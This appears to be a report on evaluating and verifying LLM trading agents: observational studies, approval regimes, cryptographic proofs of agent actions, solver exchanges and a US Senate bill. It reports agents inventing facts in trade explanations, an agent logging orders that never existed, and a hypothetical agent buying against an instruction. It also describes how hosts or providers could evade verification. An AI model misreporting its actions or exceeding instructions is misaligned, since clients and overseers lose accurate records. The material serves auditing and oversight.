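When many clients use the same model, their agents can buy the same token at about the same time. On this platform, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts did so in a single hour on 1 March, at a peak rate of 441 purchases a minute. Each purchase tends to raise the price for the next buyer. A test that gave a $300 order to just one of these agents would miss this cost. Barton and colleagues don't report how much the rush cost, but it should be possible to estimate it from the trading records.

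Their second platform ran for several months with up to 117 agents active at a time, mostly trading simulated money. Its simulator filled every order at the current market price with no slippage, so the results are weak evidence of how well the agents execute orders. They do show that small differences in performance can come from luck. Groups of agents with identical instructions ended up about $3,500 apart. In another check, the same setup lost $88 on one schedule and gained $21 when it ran 15 minutes earlier or later, a $109 difference that a client could mistake for better timing.

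Observation is better than testing at revealing faults that nobody anticipated. During one 48-hour period, a cap on the number of automatic triggers left 24 of 35 new positions without the stop-loss orders meant to limit their losses. The agents had decided correctly, but the software that carried out their decisions was at fault. On the first platform, the agents' explanations contained invented facts in 13.3% of trades at the start and 6.1% three weeks later. Barton and colleagues therefore calculate an agent's profits from the fills and never rely on its own account of them.

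Naja and colleagues also studied four agents from their own company, Hygentra. The agents closed 2,627 positions between February and August 2026, and 97.5% of the money lost on losing trades fell within limits the agents had declared in advance. This suggests the stop-loss orders worked well, but 82% of the positions were simulated. The agents placed real orders only from 21 July to 27 August, and a configuration setting disabled the automatic stops for 13 of those 38 days. About 89% of the records lacked position sizes, so nobody can calculate what a client's account would have earned. The company published its trade records, so outsiders can check the claim about losses.

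### AllPath: one agent with and without approval

*AllPath* (Zhang, 2026) is a very small study that can reveal more about how checks work. It describes a personal trading agent that Zhang built and operated from August 2026. The agent used live prices and a broker's practice account, so no money was at risk and the fills were simulated. The study belongs here because the agent ran continuously for weeks with real software and delays, and a human in charge.

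Each night the agent reviewed its day and could propose changes to its trading rules. For the first two and a half weeks, Zhang had to approve every change. For the next five weeks, the changes took effect automatically if they passed a set of coded checks. This switch did not affect orders. In both periods, some orders needed Zhang's approval and others went ahead without it.

The three kinds of check caught different problems:

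| Who or what checked | Problems caught |
|---|---|
| Coded checks | An invalid price from a data supplier; three outdated proposals that newer ones had replaced |
| The agent's nightly review | A limit on position size in the wrong units, which meant it had no effect |
| Zhang | Two rule changes based on a view of the market that Zhang didn't share; strategies that nobody was monitoring; an order that appeared to have filled 17 hours early; orders that never existed |

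The coded checks didn't reject any of the 56 changes that the agent made by itself. They could confirm that a rule was well formed and within the agent's authority, but not that it was wise. Zhang later removed 11 of the 19 rules that the agent had added in that period, after a median of eight days. The removals show that Zhang was still reviewing the agent's work, but only after the rules had been in force. They don't prove that the rules were bad, because some of the removals may have been part of a wider reorganization.

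The most serious failures passed every automatic check. Four strategies stayed in draft form for days, leaving their stop-loss orders inactive, while every screen displayed the strategies normally. In another case, the broker's system reported success but returned no order number. The agent's log recorded the orders as submitted, and five one-time trading rules switched off although their trades had never happened. Zhang noticed the error by reading the log. An automatic comparison of the log with the broker's list of orders would have caught it.

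Waiting for human approval also sometimes led to worse prices. According to the agent, approval took about 20 to 120 minutes, and the market sometimes moved the wrong way in the meantime. One rule called for selling shares in the chipmaker Micron above $1,050, but the sale went through at $1,038, at least 114 basis points lower. A purchase meant for a price below $1,030 went through at $1,034, or 39 basis points too high. The agent chose these two examples because they went badly, and a delay can also improve the price by chance. Even so, both costs are many times larger than a typical spread in a large company's shares.

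Zhang doesn't claim that either arrangement was safer. The market changed between the two periods, only 12 orders went through the approval queue, and the study examines the judgment of its own first author.

### The missing comparison group

None of these studies can show what would have happened to the same orders without the agent. Experiments with paired or randomly assigned orders can, but an observer has to find a comparison group afterwards, and that group may differ in ways that affect the results.

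Over four days in August, agents on Barton and colleagues' second platform made money on 41% of completed trades, compared with 50% for accounts of a similar size on Hyperliquid. But the comparison accounts came from the exchange's leaderboard, which may favor successful traders, and most of the agents were trading simulated money. The agents also borrowed more and bet on rising prices more often. The nine-point gap may come entirely from these differences rather than from how well the agents executed orders.

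Observers also tend to see the accounts that survive. Suppose 1,000 agents have no skill, and their yearly returns average zero with a standard deviation of 30%. If clients close every account that has lost more than 20%, about 750 remain, with an average gain of about 13%. Execution figures can be biased in the same way, because agents that pay too much for their trades lose more money and are more likely to disappear from the sample. An experimenter avoids this by fixing the list of agents at the start and reporting on all of them.

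### What brokers could publish

The best data for a client would come from ordinary brokerage accounts, but none of these studies uses such data. Robinhood's public figures cover the number of agentic accounts, how often agents use its tools and how many dollars they trade, but not the prices they get or the returns they earn. *How Effective Are LLM Trading Agents?*, by harbourfrontquant, mentions Robinhood's service but bases its assessment of such agents' performance on published research. That research also has gaps. Xu and colleagues reviewed TiMi, a system that had traded live, but couldn't obtain its separate cost records.

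A broker that provides the agent's tools has a record, left out of official execution reports, of when the agent requested a quote, what the quote was and when the order arrived. With this record, the broker could also measure trading cost against the midpoint at the time of the quote request. This measure would miss earlier delays and agents that get their prices elsewhere, but it would capture much of a slow model's processing time.

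Many customers also trade for themselves at the same broker. The broker could compare each customer's own orders with the agent's orders for that customer, matching them by stock, size and time of day. This comparison would remove some of the differences between people who use agents and people who don't. It would still be less reliable than random assignment, because customers may give their agents easier or harder trades than they keep for themselves.

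Agents' performance can be reported without publishing anyone's account. Barton and colleagues released totals but withheld the raw records, which contain user identifiers. A broker could likewise publish quarterly averages for each type of order and each major AI model, along with completion rates, cancellations and the spread of results. It could leave out any group with fewer than, say, 100 customers, or with one customer who placed more than a tenth of the orders. Customers choose the model themselves and may not tell the broker which one they use, so some orders would have to go into an "unknown" group. The averages should also include closed accounts, because otherwise the figures would lose the worst agents as clients stopped using them.

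## Cryptographic proof of what an agent did

The public wallets of crypto agents show that trades took place, but not whether software or a person chose them. Cryptography can supply part of the missing evidence by linking an order to an instruction, a program and the data the program read, with a record that the firm running the agent would find very hard to forge. The available methods differ in what they prove, what they cost and whom the client still has to trust.

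### Signed and time-stamped logs

The cheapest method makes a log hard to alter without detection. A hash function turns any file into a short fingerprint, and changing one character in the file produces a completely different one. If each log entry contains the fingerprint of the entry before it, anyone who later changes "sold 427" to "sold 400" breaks the chain from that point on. The host, meaning whoever controls the computer the agent runs on, could still rebuild the rest of the chain. So the host signs the latest fingerprint every minute and sends it to the client or a time-stamping service, and a rebuilt chain won't match the fingerprints already sent.

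This proves that the log existed in its present form by a certain time, but the host may have written false entries or left some out. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) objects that a signed receipt is only a statement by the party whose cheating the client wants to detect.

Accurate logs can also be unconnected. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, imagines a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one anyway. The retailer has a valid order, the payment service has a valid charge, and the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy. All three records are accurate, but nothing in them links the charge to that instruction.

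Luitel proposes a signed authorization that names the user, the agent, the task and its limits. A random reference number for the task would appear in every company's records, and the retailer would check the purchase against the limits before accepting it. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) already does some of this. A brokerage client could sign "sell at most 400 shares by noon", and the broker could reject an order for 427. The signed instruction would also establish the time of the client's decision, which an auditor needs to calculate implementation shortfall.

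### Notarized web sessions

Most agents call a model over the internet, so a dishonest host could invent the model's answer. A saved copy of the conversation proves little, because TLS, the encryption that protects web traffic, gives both ends of the connection the same secret keys. A host that has those keys can forge a convincing reply.

A notarized session adds a third party, the notary. The host and the notary each hold part of the keys during the session, so the host can't forge a reply alone. The notary handles only encrypted data and signs a fingerprint of the session when it ends. The host can then show the client the question and the answer while hiding passwords and private instructions.

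A notarized session proves that a particular server, such as Anthropic's, gave this answer to this request. The client must still trust the notary not to collude with the host, and trust the company that runs the model. Song lists ways such a company could save money without being noticed, including switching to a smaller model at busy times, lowering the numerical precision and dropping the early part of a long conversation. The notarized session would look equally valid in each case.

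### Secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a sealed area that the computer's owner can't read or alter. The chip takes the program's fingerprint and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. A client who knows the fingerprint of the agent's published code can check that an order came from that code rather than from an altered version or a person. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) estimates that running a model this way takes 1 to 1.3 times as long as normal.

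The client has to trust the chip's manufacturer and design, and attackers have extracted keys from such hardware. A sealed program can also receive false data. If the host feeds it yesterday's prices, it will process them correctly and order shares based on them.

The same hardware can serve as a relay (a "TEE proxy"), which passes a request to a website and signs the response. A relay is faster than a notary, but it handles the data unencrypted, so a flaw in the chip could expose the client's passwords. Relays therefore suit public data such as stock quotes.

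### Zero-knowledge proofs of a model's computation

Notaries and relays can't verify what happens inside the model provider's systems, and most providers don't offer hardware attestation. A mathematical proof can verify the model's computation. The provider first publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. After the model answers, a program expresses the calculation as a large set of equations and produces a proof that all of them hold. The client checks the proof without repeating the calculation, using random tests that a false calculation would almost certainly fail. The proof is "zero-knowledge" if it shows that the calculation is correct without revealing anything else, including the weights. The client must still trust that the mathematics is sound and that the published fingerprint belongs to the advertised model.

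In November 2026, Solberg reported in *Sable* cryptographic proofs for Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. Proving a prompt and reply of 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words) took 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor. That was about 50 times as long as producing the reply with Solberg's own software, or about 90 times as long as with a faster standard system. The result supersedes a December 2025 assessment by Grigor and colleagues, who considered such proofs practical only for small networks and put the overhead at 100 to 10,000 times the original computation. At public rental prices, Solberg's proof cost 6.4 cents, which is 0.03 basis points of a $20,000 order but 2 basis points of a $300 one. The proof can be produced after the trade, so it needn't delay execution.

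Sable is not zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 of its proofs would leak a closed model's weights, so it suits only open models. FlashProve, a system from Anthropic, hides the weights. Solberg says it handles Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model, but that by default each proof checks only one token of the reply. According to Song, proving takes 71 to 93 times as long as the model takes to read the prompt.

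Models normally use floating-point arithmetic, and rounding can make the results vary slightly with the hardware and the other requests in progress. Both systems therefore generate proofs for a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. The most likely next token is the same in Sable's version and the original at 86.3% of positions. The agent would have to trade with the whole-number version, or the proof would be for a slightly different model from the one that placed the order.

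Published times also depend heavily on the test. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) measured an older system, zkLLM, at 33.6 seconds for 1,024 tokens on a model with 7 billion parameters. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured the same system at 388 seconds on a model of that size.

Some researchers reduce the work by proving only a random sample of the computation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) did this for Llama-2-70B, proving five of 163 parts in 1,259 seconds on ordinary processors, for a text of at most eight tokens. The 1,259 seconds exclude running the whole-number version of the model, which took 97.4% of the total time, so the full run lasted at least 13 hours. Two of the five parts were fixed and three were chosen at random from the other 161, so a host that falsified one of those 161 would have had about a 2% chance of getting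 caught.

Song's design samples the ordinary floating-point computation, so it does not need the whole-number version. At its default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation and still pass. Song chose that threshold to catch a provider that swaps the entire model, which makes nearly all the work wrong.

### VET: tying each decision to a declared agent

VET, short for "verifiable execution traces", combines these methods for agents that run on someone else's computer. The threat is a dishonest host. Grigor and colleagues cite developers who impersonated their own agents for financial gain. They assume that the host may replace the model, alter its inputs, invent its outputs or hold some of them back, while the companies that supply the model and the data behave correctly. VET works as follows:

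1. The developer publishes an Agent Identity Document. It names the model and every tool the agent may use, and specifies what kind of proof each requires and how to check it. The document's fingerprint is the agent's ID, so a different model means a different ID.
2. The document also contains fingerprints of the code that writes each request and reads each reply. If the host slips "always buy this token" into the instructions, the request no longer matches that code.
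3. Whenever the agent calls the model or a tool, the host collects a proof of the exchange.
4. The client checks every proof and then checks that the exchanges fit together. The prices that the data tool returned must appear in the request to the model, for example, and the order must appear in the model's reply.

Grigor and colleagues prove that the combination is secure if its parts are, but only against attackers that every part can withstand. Notarizing the model's replies doesn't help much if the host can make up the prices.

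Their demonstration agent, VeriTrade, trades cryptocurrencies. It fetches prices from CoinGecko and market sentiment from Polymarket through a secure relay, gets a decision from Claude Haiku 4.5 in a notarized session, and trades on the exchange CoW Swap. Over 20 runs, a decision took 5.8 seconds on average, compared with 4.2 seconds when the model's replies also went through the relay. The price of a stock with 2% daily volatility typically moves 1.7 basis points in the extra 1.6 seconds, in the client's favor about as often as against. Grigor and colleagues measured these delays but not the prices VeriTrade got.

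They also timed single messages to several models, in seconds:

| Model | Direct | Secure relay | Notarized, 1st message | Notarized, 32nd message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.18 | 2.29 | 3.30 | 7.30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 | 1.97 | 2.46 | 6.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 | 4.68 | 5.34 | 8.86 |
| Ministral 3B | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.33 | 5.94 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.90 | 1.06 | 1.59 | 6.03 |

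For the first message, notarized sessions took less than three times as long as direct calls, which Grigor and colleagues describe as the typical overhead. By the 32nd message, only Claude Sonnet 4.5 was still below three times, and the smallest model took almost eight times as long. The delay grows because the agent resends the whole conversation with every message. Summarizing older messages or starting a new session for each order would limit the delay.

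VET's most serious limit for a trading client is that the host can choose what to reveal. If the host runs the agent five times on the same data, and the agent decides four times to hold and once to buy, the host can present only the decision to buy, with a valid proof. It can also delay an order or reuse an old proof, because VET doesn't establish when a decision was made. Grigor and colleagues suggest adding time stamps or unpredictable public random numbers. A client could also demand exactly one proof for each scheduled decision and treat a missing one as a fault.

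VET also depends on the notary being honest, and so far it covers only agents with one model that makes its calls in sequence. It would have to be extended to cover a team of agents like the one Edsman runs in his Robinhood account.

### Exchanges that enforce a minimum price

VeriTrade's choice of exchange adds a guarantee that completed trades meet a minimum price. On CoW Swap, which runs on CoW Protocol, the client or agent signs an order that states what it will sell, the least it will accept and when the order expires. Specialized traders called solvers compete to fill it. They may use their own funds, trade on other exchanges or match the order with another client's. A smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain, completes the trade only if it meets the signed terms.

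Suppose an agent is selling 10 ether at a market price of $3,000 each and signs an order with a minimum of $29,700. Two solvers offer $29,940 and $29,970, and the client receives the higher amount. The contract guarantees only $29,700. The other $270, or 90 basis points of the order's market value, came from competition between the solvers. If only one solver had bid, it could have offered $29,701.

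UniswapX, a rival system, can use a falling price instead. The order might start at $30,000 and drop to $29,700 over a minute, and the first solver to accept fills it. A solver that waits earns more but may lose the order to another. The contract enforces the schedule, so the client always gets at least the amount due when the order is filled.

The contracts check the signature, the quantity, the expiry and the minimum price, but not whether a solver could have done better. CoW Protocol also chooses the winning solver outside the blockchain, so a client relies on the organization behind it to run the auction properly and to penalize solvers that break its rules.

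Studies suggest that the competition improves prices slightly. Bachu, Wan and Moallemi (2024), in *Quantifying Price Improvement in Order Flow Auctions*, found an average gain of 4 to 5 basis points, which would be $12 to $15 on the $30,000 order. The gain came mainly from added competition for large trades. Yuminaga, Chen and Sui (2025), in *Execution Welfare Across Solver-based DEXes*, found that clients did better with solvers than with plain trading through Uniswap within certain ranges of trade size. The benefit was clearer for ether than for a less established token. Both studies compare solvers only with other ways of trading on a blockchain, so neither establishes that clients got the best price available anywhere. In a theoretical model, Chitra and colleagues (2024) found that the cost of taking part keeps some solvers out, which may leave an order with few bidders.

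The minimum matters most when competition fails, and an autonomous agent usually sets it. If the agent signs a minimum of $15,000 for the same 10 ether, the contract enforces almost nothing. The client can prevent this by requiring every minimum to be within, say, 0.5% of a price from an independent source.

### A complete log of a bad trade

Suppose a client signs this instruction at 10:00: "Buy 10,000 shares by noon, as cheaply as you can." The midpoint is $50.00. A minute later the agent sends a single market order for all 10,000 shares and pays an average of $50.30. The purchase costs 60 basis points, or $3,000. Every step has its proof:

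| Evidence | What it proves |
|---|---|
| Client's signed instruction | The agent had two hours to buy 10,000 shares |
| Market data signed by a secure relay | The agent saw a bid of $49.98 and an offer of $50.02 |
| Notarized reply from the model's provider | The provider's model chose one large market order |
| Broker's signed confirmation | The client bought 10,000 shares at an average of $50.30 |

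Nobody tampered with anything. A zero-knowledge proof could also show that the provider ran the advertised model, which would make the client even more confident that the decision came from that model.

The order cost $3,000, while the square-root rule estimated about 12 basis points, or $600, for a similar purchase spread evenly over two hours. The log doesn't prove that the client could have saved the $2,400 difference, because the agent never sent smaller orders and nobody knows what they would have cost. If good news had lifted the stock to $50.60 by 10:30, trading more slowly would have cost more. Evidence that the agent trades too fast has to come from many such orders or from an experiment.

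A more specific instruction would make the log more useful. If the client had signed "buy no more than 1,000 shares in any ten minutes", the same records would prove that the agent broke the rule, regardless of how the price moved afterwards.

### The AI AGENT Act

A US Senate bill, the AI AGENT Act (S. 5051), would make some of these records compulsory. Senator Mark Warner introduced it on 21 July 2026. The Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation the same day (U.S. Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) described it as pending there and likely to change.

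The bill mainly concerns agents that shop and manage accounts on large online platforms. As Davis Wright Tremaine summarizes it, agents would have to keep real-time auditable records, follow the user's instructions, avoid self-dealing, and act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person. Users couldn't waive these duties. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would identify or develop standards for giving an agent limited authority, revoking it, and verifying the agent's identity and actions. These provisions would address some of what Foster, Sherman and their colleagues asked the SEC in June.

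The bill's reach into brokerage accounts is less clear. The June discussion draft from Senator Mark Warner's office, *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), includes personal finance but covers only platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in a month, which excludes most brokers. It also treats a person who runs an agent for their own use as the agent's provider, so a client who connects a homemade agent to a covered broker would have to register it with the Federal Trade Commission and make sure it kept records. The draft directs the commission to coordinate its rules with three banking and consumer-finance agencies, but not with the SEC.

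Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill doesn't settle who bears the loss when an agent exceeds its authority. Luitel adds that the bill wouldn't expressly require companies to link their records from the user's instruction to the final transaction. NIST's own work on agent identity, which began with a concept paper in February 2026, initially excludes agents from untrusted outside sources. The draft bill requires records of "actions taken on the user's behalf" and requires that they be available to the user on request. A trading agent could arguably comply by listing its orders and cancellations but leaving out the quotes it read beforehand.
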